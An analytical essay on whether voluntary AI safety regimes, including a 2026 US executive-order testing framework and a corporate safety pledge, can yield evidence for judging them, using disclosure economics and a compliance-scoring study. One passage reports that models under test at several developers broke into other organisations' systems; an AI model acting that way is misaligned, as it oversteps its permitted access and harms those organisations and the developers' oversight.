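# Can voluntary AI safety regimes produce the evidence needed to judge them?

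## Voluntary AI safety regimes and what it takes to judge one

A voluntary AI safety regime is a set of safety commitments that an AI company may decline or leave without legal penalty. The alternative is a binding rule, a legal duty backed by a penalty. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, observed in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that US federal policy towards frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) has relied largely on a voluntary approach. It added that members may face a choice between keeping that approach and introducing federal requirements to test certain models before release.

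The record of the voluntary period is the obvious evidence for making that choice, but it is hard to interpret because the companies being judged produce much of it. They decide whether to join and, in many arrangements, what to disclose about themselves afterwards. There may be few known failures because the companies were careful or because nobody looked for them.

### The main forms

Voluntary regimes differ in who writes the commitments and who checks whether a company keeps them. The simplest is a company's own safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The developer writes down which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply if a model has them, and it can amend the policy whenever it likes.

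An industry code, or code of practice, is a written set of commitments drawn up by or with a whole industry. Legislators sometimes link these codes to a statute, as the European Union did with its code for general-purpose AI models.

Companies also negotiate pledges with governments. Seven American companies made one to the Biden administration in July 2023, and eight more joined that September. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep it until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks stating when a model's risks would become intolerable and what they would do about it. In early December 2026, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles", which a British nonprofit drafted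 after a meeting with King Charles III, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

In voluntary government testing, a developer gives a public body a model to test, usually before releasing it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency, already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

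The last form is the self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets rules for its members and enforces them, sometimes under a government agency's supervision. Proposals for an AI version usually start from the example of FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

Under safety policies, codes and pledges, the public mostly has to rely on self-reporting, which is a company's own account of whether it kept a commitment. Government testing and self-regulatory organisations could provide an independent check, meaning a test, audit or inspection whose subject, timing and publication the company does not control. This definition is demanding, and the condition most likely to go unmet is publication. A government laboratory may test a model rigorously and on its own schedule, but the test adds nothing to the public record if nobody outside learns the result.

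### The testing framework under Executive Order 14409

The United States gained two voluntary AI safety regimes in 2026, a testing framework and a pledge. The framework began with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. By the same deadline, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is above the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help select those partners.

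Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the agencies had finished by the deadline. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The administration has not published the framework.

The public therefore knows about the contents only through leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said that neither criterion was clearly defined. Companies are to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and officials from several parts of the administration run the review. Submitted models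 are kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees may face limits on using them. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. If this account is right, the government sees a nearly finished product and little of how the company trained it.

Efforts to make the text public have failed so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups asked for it in September, in a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that some portions might need to stay secret, but argued that Congress needs the framework while it works on its own rules. The signatories included both Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree on regulation. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information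 Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. The government's index of the records includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government claims three exemptions for this document, covering classified information, material that another statute protects, and internal deliberations or legal advice.

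Outsiders can see only the text of the executive order and whatever developers choose to announce, such as Google's statement in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. They cannot see which models crossed the threshold, how long the government had them, what the testers found, or whether the developers changed anything as a result. Publishing the seven pages would help outsiders understand the rules of the process, but the benchmark may stay classified, in which case they still could not tell which models should have gone through the process. The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch errors.

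Commentators also disagree about whether the framework is voluntary. It is on paper, because Section 3 expressly rules out reading the order as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the institutional machinery behind it. The argument that it is not voluntary rests mainly on what happened that same June. The government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before the models returned, as Forlini (2026) recounted in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Officials then worked closely with OpenAI ahead of its July release of GPT-5.6. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets,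 told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, which is on the political left, uses almost the same phrase.

Both camps are partly right, because they are talking about different legal powers. The order creates no penalty for declining a review, but it leaves every agency's existing authority intact, including export controls. A developer that declines might face no penalty under the framework and still have its model placed under export controls for some other stated reason. The June episode came before the framework existed, so it is evidence of what the government is willing to do, not of how the framework operates. The framework won't be properly tested until a developer declines a review and releases its model anyway.

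The answer affects how the record should later be interpreted. Suppose every leading developer submits every model. If the companies were free to refuse, that is a striking success for voluntary testing. If they submitted because they remembered what happened in June, it shows what a credible threat can do, and a legislature would be wrong to take it as proof that threats are unnecessary.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

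The pledge followed on 29 September, when Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document. It goes by two names. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term Trump now prefers for AI in general. Trump posted the official text on his social network, Truth Social, with a page of signatures. It has four points:

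1. The company runs internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These include cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
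3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. They acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump described the agreement as "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, adding that it is very hard for anyone to "get into these models".

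An outsider starts with more information here than with the testing framework, because she knows who signed and can read what they signed. She could find out whether a company has a board committee, and perhaps whether it has hired an auditor. But under the fourth point, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Neither Mascellino nor Duball mentions any duty to publish them, or any rule about who picks the auditor and what the auditor may examine. So the external audit may or may not be an independent check in the sense above. It would be one if the auditor had access to training runs and the right to publish, but the third point also seems to allow an auditor whom the company hires to review a set of policy documents and who reports in confidence.

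The term "internal controls" is also ambiguous. It might mean tests of the model itself, the access controls and logging around it, or the company's procedures for deciding on a release. A company that does one of these well and neglects the others could reasonably say that it has kept its word. A commitment this loose is hard to violate, and violations are hard to catch. The 2023 pledges had the same gap. They also called for third-party oversight, but the reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, views the new document more favourably, as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but he also finds that it leaves questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the document was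 "a start".

### Three judgements

Asking whether a voluntary AI safety regime "works" can mean asking whether the companies complied, whether the regime changed what they did, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another, and answering each requires different data.

A company that has hired outside auditors for years can comply fully with a pledge to have external audits without changing anything. Another company that had never let an auditor in might respond to the same pledge by hiring one for only half of its models. It would break its commitment, but the pledge would have changed its conduct more than the first company's. Sound audits could also leave a danger in place at both companies, because the auditors might correctly confirm that every control works as designed while a new model has an ability for which nobody designed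 a control.

Judging compliance requires duties specific enough that a company could fail to meet them, and some way to see what the company did. A company is noncompliant if it fails to do what a commitment says, whether or not anyone finds out, so a list of known failures is not enough. For example, researchers who scored companies on the 2023 commitments relied largely on what those companies publish.

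Judging whether a regime changed a company's conduct requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the regime. The part of the conduct that the regime caused is called the regime's additionality. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so analysts usually compare members with non-members, or the same companies before and after they joined. Both comparisons are open to selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the companies that join, or the information they disclose, differ systematically from the rest. For example, cautious companies may be the most likely to sign a safety pledge, in which case members will look safer than non-members even if the pledge does nothing.

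If the signatories' controls improve in 2027, it will be especially hard to tell whether the Joint Commitment was the cause. Its six signatories include most of the leading American developers, so there are few similar companies outside it to compare them with. They signed after a summer in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems, and embarrassment alone might have led them to tighten their controls. California's SB 53 also already imposes some legal transparency duties.

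Judging the remaining risk requires different evidence, about what the models can do, how often safeguards fail, and how bad the consequences would be. It also requires evidence about models outside the regime. Nolan reported that open-weight models from Chinese developers are among those that worry Washington most, and the testing framework appears not to cover them. Even complete data would not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that is a judgement about how much danger people should have to bear and for what benefit.

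The three questions should be kept separate because they point to different remedies. If companies break sound commitments, penalties might help. If companies keep their commitments and the risk is still too high, the commitments are the wrong ones, and writing them into law unchanged would achieve little. A regime with no additionality may be harmless, but it is no argument against a binding rule, because companies would have behaved just as well without it. Companies sometimes point instead to the fact that commitments have been adopted. OpenAI, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, lists developers' adoption of the White House commitments among the building blocks of a safety framework that the country already has. Adoption is easy to verify, but it doesn't answer any of the three questions.

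### What a count of violations can tell

Compliance looks like the easiest of the three to measure. One could simply count the violations that come to light. But a violation has to pass through two filters before it reaches the public: somebody must discover it, and somebody must then report it. That gives an identity:

**reported violations = duties × violation rate × detection rate × reporting rate**

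A duty here is one thing that one company must do in a given period, so ten companies with twenty commitments each have 200 duties. The violation rate is the share of duties that companies fail to perform. The detection rate is the share of actual violations that somebody discovers, and the reporting rate is the share of discovered violations that become public. The identity assumes that there are no false reports. Here are two regimes with 200 duties each:

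| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | 200 | 200 |
| Violation rate | 5% | 40% |
| Actual violations | 10 | 80 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Violations that somebody discovers | 8 | 16 |
| Reporting rate | 100% | 50% |
| **Reported violations** | **8** | **8** |
| Violations the public never hears about | 2 | 72 |

Companies in regime B break their commitments eight times as often as companies in regime A, but the two regimes have identical public records. An outsider who knows only that there were 200 duties and 8 reports can work out that the rates of violation, detection and reporting multiply to 4%. The violation rate could therefore be anywhere from 4%, if every violation were found and reported, to 100%. A count of zero reports is even less informative, because it is equally consistent with perfect compliance and with a failure to detect any violations.

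Trends in reported violations are no more reliable than totals. Suppose regime B brings in competent auditors. Detection rises from 20% to 60%, and companies, knowing this, cut their violation rate from 40% to 30%. Actual violations fall from 80 to 60, but reported violations rise from 8 to 18 (60 × 60% × 50%). A newspaper would describe the regime as in decline, although detection and compliance both improved. Reported violations can also fall because detection gets worse, so a company can improve its record by looking less hard for violations.

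A single detection rate also combines duties that differ greatly in how visible a breach is. If a company promises to publish a safety policy and does not, anyone can check online, so detection is close to 100%. If it promises to monitor a model during training and skips a week, perhaps a dozen employees know. A regime can therefore build up an excellent record on its visible duties while the count provides almost no evidence about the hidden ones. For frontier models, many of the duties that affect safety are hidden.

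For the two American arrangements, most of the terms in the identity are unknown. An outsider can't count the duties under the testing framework because she doesn't know which models it covers. She can roughly count those under the Joint Commitment, where six companies with four points each have 24 duties on the coarsest reading. She has no figure for any of the three rates under either arrangement. To work out the violation rate, somebody would have to estimate the detection and reporting rates separately or inspect a sample of duties directly, regardless of what the companies have reported about them. Without that, the companies largely determine the reporting rate.

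## Theory: what companies reveal when reporting is optional

Even when companies can choose what to tell the public about their safety record, they may have reason to disclose bad results. In 1981 two economists, working separately, explained that under certain conditions outsiders will assume the worst about a company that discloses nothing, so almost every company does better by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling. If the conditions held for AI, nobody would need to force companies to disclose anything.

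### How silence gives a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. A buyer knows only that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, while the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

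Suppose auditors have scored the safeguards of five AI developers at 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Outsiders know the five scores but not which developer got which, and each developer wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible. If none of them publishes its score, outsiders can only assume the average, 50, for each. The developers with 90 and 70 therefore publish. Outsiders now know that the silent developers have 50, 30 and 10, which average 30, so the one with 50 publishes too. The remaining two average 20, so the one with 30 publishes as well. Outsiders then know that the last developer scored 10, whether or not it publishes.

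In Grossman's model, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses what data to show to a decision-maker, such as a customer or a regulator. The decision-maker does best to be extremely sceptical about anything missing, and the interested party's best response is to disclose everything.

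The argument needs a good deal to be true:

- The company knows the relevant facts, and outsiders know that it does.
- Whatever it discloses is true, and outsiders can check it.
- Disclosing and checking cost next to nothing.
- Outsiders can absorb everything the company tells them, and they hold silence against it.
- Everybody agrees on which facts are good news, and the company always gains from looking better.

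In practice, sellers often don't disclose information. In their review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) put the reasons for this first among the theoretical questions. Each of the five assumptions is doubtful for frontier AI.

### Where the argument breaks down

Grossman's diamond seller can state a stone's weight and guarantee it, but a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world tells his patients nothing, because "best" has no agreed meaning. Many AI safety commitments, including the Joint Commitment's promise of "internal controls", are closer to the doctor's claim.

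Grossman suggested that sellers whose product's quality is hard to describe could offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. An AI company could similarly promise to pay if its model caused a specified harm. This would work for harms that people can trace to a particular model and that the company can afford to pay for, but the disasters that most worry governments may not meet either condition.

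The cost of publishing can also keep companies silent. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University teaching slides by Smith, covers models by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in which disclosure is expensive, perhaps because competitors learn from it. Suppose that companies' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points. If every company below some threshold T stays silent, outsiders will estimate the silent companies' average score at T/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T − 10 = T/2, and T is 20. The bottom fifth of companies stay silent. Silence is still a bad sign in this model, but outsiders can't distinguish a silent company that scored 2 from one that scored 19. If publishing costs 30 points, the threshold rises to 60, and at 50 points or more nobody publishes.

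Smith also shows that some distributions of scores allow more than one stable threshold, and that every company then does at least as well under the threshold with less disclosure. An industry that writes its own code therefore has some reason to settle on a norm of disclosing little. Hotz and Xiao showed that good and bad producers alike may prefer not to disclose even when disclosure is free, because better information can make customers more willing to switch, which pushes prices down.

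The most serious problem for AI is probably that outsiders often don't know whether a company has anything to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not damage the business. In his model, as Smith presents it, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

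If scores are spread evenly as before and publishing is free again, but 20% of companies have no score, the threshold settles at about 31. About 25% of all companies are then hiding a low score and another 20% have nothing to publish, so a silent company is only slightly more likely than not to be hiding something. If half of all companies have no score, the threshold rises to about 41. About 71% of companies are then silent, most of them because they have no score to publish.

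An outsider can seldom tell whether an AI developer has tested a given model for a given danger, so a developer that withholds a bad result looks the same as one that never ran the test. Chance determines who is uninformed in Dye's model, but AI developers choose which tests to run, and they have a reason to skip a test if not having run it excuses their silence.

Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered what happens when investors learn something damaging from a source other than the company. A manager who had withheld mildly bad information may then release it to show that matters are not as bad as investors fear. A company that publishes a detailed account just after outsiders expose a problem may therefore well have had the information for some time.

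The audience also has limited attention. Milgrom considered a salesman with many pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones. By this logic, a developer that has forty test results and readers who will look at only ten would publish its best ten. Readers who understand this still learn that none of the other thirty is better than the worst of the ten.

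But people are often less suspicious than that. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which a sender could disclose a piece of information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and how much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, which they predicted accurately on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes, which a legislator who judges a voluntary AI regime only once does not get.

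Finally, the audiences for AI safety information disagree about what counts as good news. A test showing that a model is very good at finding software flaws may attract customers and alarm officials. Smith mentions a disclosure model by Wagenhofer in which good news can provoke someone into an action that harms the firm. In some of its equilibria, the firm discloses only middling results. A developer in that position might publish enough to look competent and withhold its most striking results.

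### Confessing to an enforcer

A broken commitment is harder to disclose than a mediocre score, because admitting to it may bring a penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled when a rational offender would confess to an authority that examines people at random. Someone who has committed a harmful act and keeps quiet is caught with probability p and then pays a penalty s. If he confesses, he pays a smaller penalty r for certain and the authority does not examine him. He confesses if r is no more than p × s.

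An offender who faces a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of 100 can expect to lose 20 on average by staying silent, so reporting is worthwhile if the certain penalty for it is just under 20. This reduction of slightly more than 80% hardly weakens deterrence, because the offender expected to lose only 20 anyway, and it saves the authority the expense of examining people who have confessed. If the authority cut the penalty for confessing to 10, offenders would still confess, but acts that bring a benefit of between 10 and 20 would become worth committing.

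Confession depends on inspection in this model. If there is no chance of detection, nobody will volunteer to pay anything. Careless inspection also discourages confession. Suppose the 20% is the chance of an inspection, and inspectors miss a quarter of the violations at the sites they inspect. Silence then costs 15 on average, so an offender who would pay 18 for confessing will stay quiet.

Kaplow and Shavell also gave reasons why many real offenders don't come forward. The discount may be too small. Offenders may underestimate the risk of being caught, or have good reason to think they won't be. They may also not know they have broken the rules, as when a firm doesn't realise that a chemical it uses is regulated as toxic. A developer that kept poor logs of a training run could also be unaware of its violations.

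### The same calculation without a regulator

Nobody fines a company for breaking a voluntary pledge, so nobody can offer it a discount for owning up. Disclosure still has a price, in bad press, lost contracts or awkward questions from legislators. Call that price 10. If the company conceals the failure, there is a 20% chance that somebody finds out, and then the company pays the same 10 plus an extra penalty, k, for the concealment. Reporting pays only if

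**10 ≤ 0.2 × (10 + k)**

so k must be at least 40. If k is zero, concealment costs 2 on average and disclosure costs 10, and a company that cares only about these costs will never report. More generally, if disclosure costs D and the detection rate is p, then k must be at least D × (1 − p) / p. The requirement rises steeply as detection gets worse:

| Detection rate | Smallest k that makes reporting pay, if disclosure costs 10 |
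|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 40 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 5% | 190 |

In this formula, the required k grows in proportion to the cost of disclosure, so a failure that would cost 100 to disclose needs a k of 400 at the same 20% detection rate. If the penalty for concealment is 40 whatever the company hid, the company will report failures that cost up to 10 to disclose and conceal any that would cost more. The record would then fill up with minor lapses, which readers might take as a sign of candour. Serious failures may be easier to detect, and people may punish their concealment more harshly, but neither effect is guaranteed to be large enough to make companies disclose them.

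Several groups could supply k when no regulator does. Customers, including large ones such as governments that buy AI services, could write contracts that let them leave a supplier that hid a failure. Investors could sue. Reputation also matters, because AI companies expect to publish safety reports for years, and readers will discount later reports from a company they catch hiding something. Grossman excluded reputation by assuming that the seller would never deal with the buyer again. Smith points to reputation and litigation as possible reasons managers release bad news more often than the standard models predict.

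Journalists, whistleblowers and, depending on who pays them, auditors mostly raise the detection rate, which lowers the k that a regime needs. Legal protection for companies that report their own failures would reduce the 10. A government that responded to such a report with export controls would increase it and discourage other companies from reporting.

The threat of legislation adds less to k than it might seem to. Suppose that a law would cost each of six companies 60, and that a scandal over one company's concealment makes the law ten percentage points more likely. That company's own expected loss is 6, far short of 40. The other five lose 30 between them, which gives them a reason to punish a member that hides its failures, but also a reason to help hide a failure if they learn of it before the public does. When Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding", he was in effect relying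 on reputation alone to supply k.

### Who joins, and why

The threat of legislation better explains why companies join. *Motivating Without Mandates*, a review of environmental programmes by Coglianese and Nash (2016), reports that Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled a firm facing possible regulation and found that its voluntary efforts increase as the threat grows. For example, if a law would cost a company 100 and the company thinks the law has a 30% chance of passing, it should accept voluntary measures costing up to 30 to remove the threat. If the chance is 60%, it should accept up to 60. The government may also agree, because a deal saves it the trouble of regulating, although the public may get less protection than a law would have provided.

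Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) looked instead at the people who would lobby for the law. As Innes and Sam (2008) describe their work in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, companies can cut pollution voluntarily to deter environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards. Because campaigns are expensive, the companies only have to do enough that the remaining gain from a law is less than the cost of campaigning for it. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to a group and the campaign would cost 35. Voluntary measures worth 16 reduce the possible gain to 34, so the group doesn't campaign, and the companies avoid the law by providing about a third of what it would have achieved. Companies in concentrated industries can coordinate this more easily, and frontier AI is concentrated enough that six signatures cover most of the leading American developers.

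In both models, companies make an effort because they are under pressure. If a legislature stopped considering the subject because the companies had a good record, it would remove the pressure that produced that record.

Other companies join to get lighter scrutiny from regulators. Coglianese and Nash report that firms in voluntary environmental programmes tended to be larger than firms outside them, to release more toxic material and to face more regulation. Such firms have the most to gain from a friendlier relationship with inspectors, who watch them most closely. Innes and Sam studied one such programme, 33/50, in which American firms pledged to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Although the Environmental Protection Agency said that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement, Innes and Sam found evidence that firms joined expecting lighter scrutiny and that they received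 it.

Lighter scrutiny of members makes the evidence less reliable as well as rewarding the wrong companies. If members get fewer inspections, the detection rate falls in the group whose record people will later study. A fall from 20% to 10% raises the required k from 40 to 90. Outsiders would find fewer failures and members would confess to fewer, even if no member had behaved better. Membership is also a poor guide to quality, because a careless developer may sign a pledge for its reputation.

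### When the record will decide the rule

Now suppose legislators say they will use the voluntary record to decide whether to pass a binding rule. Admitting a failure then has a second cost. If an admission costs a company 10 in bad press and raises by 25 percentage points the chance of a law that would cost it 60, the total expected cost is 25. At a detection rate of 20%, k must then be at least 100, instead of 40, for the company to report. Any company facing a k between those two figures would have reported before the announcement and will conceal after it, so the announcement reduces the evidence legislators planned to use.

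Companies can also adapt earlier, by running fewer tests or by writing commitments too vague to break. They may withhold even good results, because a developer that shows it can test a model thoroughly for biological risks in a week, at little expense, also shows that a law requiring the test would be cheap to obey.

However, a developer with excellent safeguards has a reason to publish, because it suffers if legislators lump it together with careless rivals. Once it has published, the next-best developer looks worse for staying silent. Legislators could strengthen this effect by announcing that they will assume the worst about any company that does not report. The best performers may even want a law. Innes and Sam cite models in which firms exceed their legal duties to bring about tighter standards that will hurt their competitors more than themselves.

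Which argument is stronger depends largely on who bears the consequences of a disclosure. If the company that discloses gets the reward, such as a contract or lighter duties, unravelling may occur. But a general law applies to every company. Suppose legislators judge an industry of six companies by its average and have been crediting each company with a score of 40. One company then publishes a score of 90. If the legislators leave their view of the other five unchanged, the average rises to about 48. If they mark each silent company down by 10 points, as they should under the unravelling argument, the average stays at 40. The good performer has then paid to disclose and is as likely to face the law as before.

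Company-specific consequences would fix that problem, but legislators would still have to interpret silence correctly. In the earlier example where 20% of companies had no score, nearly half of the silent companies had no score to report. To penalise concealment without penalising those companies, legislators would first have to find out who had run which tests, and a voluntary regime may let companies withhold that too.

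## Scoring AI companies on what they publish

Anyone who scores AI companies on their safety commitments has to decide how to score a company that has published nothing on a subject. Researchers have chosen different methods, and their results depend heavily on that choice.

### The 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores all 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledge, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It breaks the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the pledge's wording. For example, the commitment on the security of model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model) becomes three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff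 who need it.

A company got a point only if it had itself published enough to show that it did what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports, outside analyses and anything published after 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Those scores were open to reasonable disagreement, largely because the commitments were vague and the companies' documents varied in detail.

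The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did best on watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%, and worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would probably have advertised anyway, but none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

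Part of the difference between 92% and 17% comes from the scoring rules. A company that makes no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking. A company that mostly uses other firms' models could get zero for protecting weights, though the researchers acknowledge that this commitment made little sense for such companies. A single company's score can also shift the weights average. A table in an early version of the paper gives Palantir all three points, which would raise the average to 23%, while the text gives it none.

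These figures describe what companies had published by the end of 2024. Several of the companies have since rewritten the policies that the researchers read.

### What a score of 17% can mean

The 17% for model weights is 8 points out of a possible 48. The other 40 scores are zeros, and a zero can mean that the company did not comply or that it published no proof.

If everything the companies published is true, they kept at least 8 of the 48 duties. They may have kept any number of the other 40 without disclosing it, so the compliance rate is between 17% and 100%. If some of the disclosures may be false, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because a company can describe an insider-threat programme that hardly exists. In that case, the published data don't narrow the range at all. Similarly, the overall average of 52% implies a compliance rate between 52% and 100% if the disclosures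 are true, but sets no lower limit if they may be false.

If the disclosures are true, the score is the product of two rates:

**score = compliance rate × share of kept duties that the company proves in public**

If companies publish proof of half of what they do, a score of 17% implies that they kept about 33% of their commitments. If they publish proof of only a fifth, it implies that they kept about 83%. Companies have better reasons to be secretive about security than about most other subjects, so the low score for securing model weights may be due more to missing proof than to broken commitments. The data don't show how much more.

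A company can also score zero because it had no duty to perform. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. A signatory that never released such a model had few duties under either text, but the researchers scored every company on its flagship model.

Even a point may be weak evidence of good conduct, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps when the company was also doing something that undermined them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

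The ambiguity nearly disappears for public reporting, one of the eight commitments, because it is a commitment to publish. If a company promised to report its safety evaluations and researchers found no report, the company broke its promise, unless the promise didn't cover its models or the researchers missed a document. Only about a third of the companies got the point for reporting safety evaluations, which is much better evidence of noncompliance than the lower score for weights.

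Wang and colleagues anticipated the objection that they were scoring disclosure. They accept that only the public reporting commitment obliges companies to publish anything, and that a company may have security reasons for saying little. They reply that companies that make a prominent public pledge and say they favour transparency should show how they have kept it. They add that at least one company had published evidence for each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably say more without risking their security.

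This is a good argument about what companies owe the public, since confirming that an insider-threat programme exists would hardly help a thief. But the scores still don't measure compliance. A legislator who said that companies had kept 17% of their promises on model weights would be holding them to a duty to publish that they never accepted. She could fairly say that the pledge's wording prevents outsiders from checking it.

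The researchers' scepticism did add something to the companies' own accounts, because a careful reader can notice that a claim doesn't match a commitment even if she can't check whether the claim is true. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards programme for people who report security flaws, without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems.

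In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with hers. The agreement is weak confirmation, because both studies relied on what companies chose to say.

### Early signers and members of the Frontier Model Forum

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 42.5% for those that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier models, averaged 74%, and the ten other companies averaged 39%. These differences alone do not establish that joining early, or joining the Forum, made companies take their commitments more seriously.

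The two comparisons are almost the same, however, because six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 are the six Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored about 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. One company is weak evidence, but its score does not support the idea that signing early explains the difference in scores.

The scoring rules also favoured Forum members directly. Wang and colleagues treated membership as evidence that a company shared information with other companies and that it belonged to a body that shared information about risks. All six members got both points, which are worth nearly 7 percentage points on a 30-point scale. Excluding those two indicators for every company reduces the gap between members and non-members from about 35 percentage points to a little over 30.

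Most of the gap therefore remains, but members and non-members were different kinds of company to begin with. The White House wrote its first text with frontier models in mind and named models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon as examples. Much of the pledge is a poor fit for non-members such as Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signers' business practices were better aligned with the commitments. Large AI developers also have more staff to write the documents that earn points.

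The joining dates also give reason to doubt that membership raised scores. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum only in May 2024, seven months before the cut-off, yet each scored 67%, well ahead of the best non-member, IBM, at 53%. Membership would have had to change both companies very quickly to explain that lead. Members did score higher, but the study has no scores from before July 2023 to test whether the future members were already ahead, so the gap is not evidence that membership had an effect.

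### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

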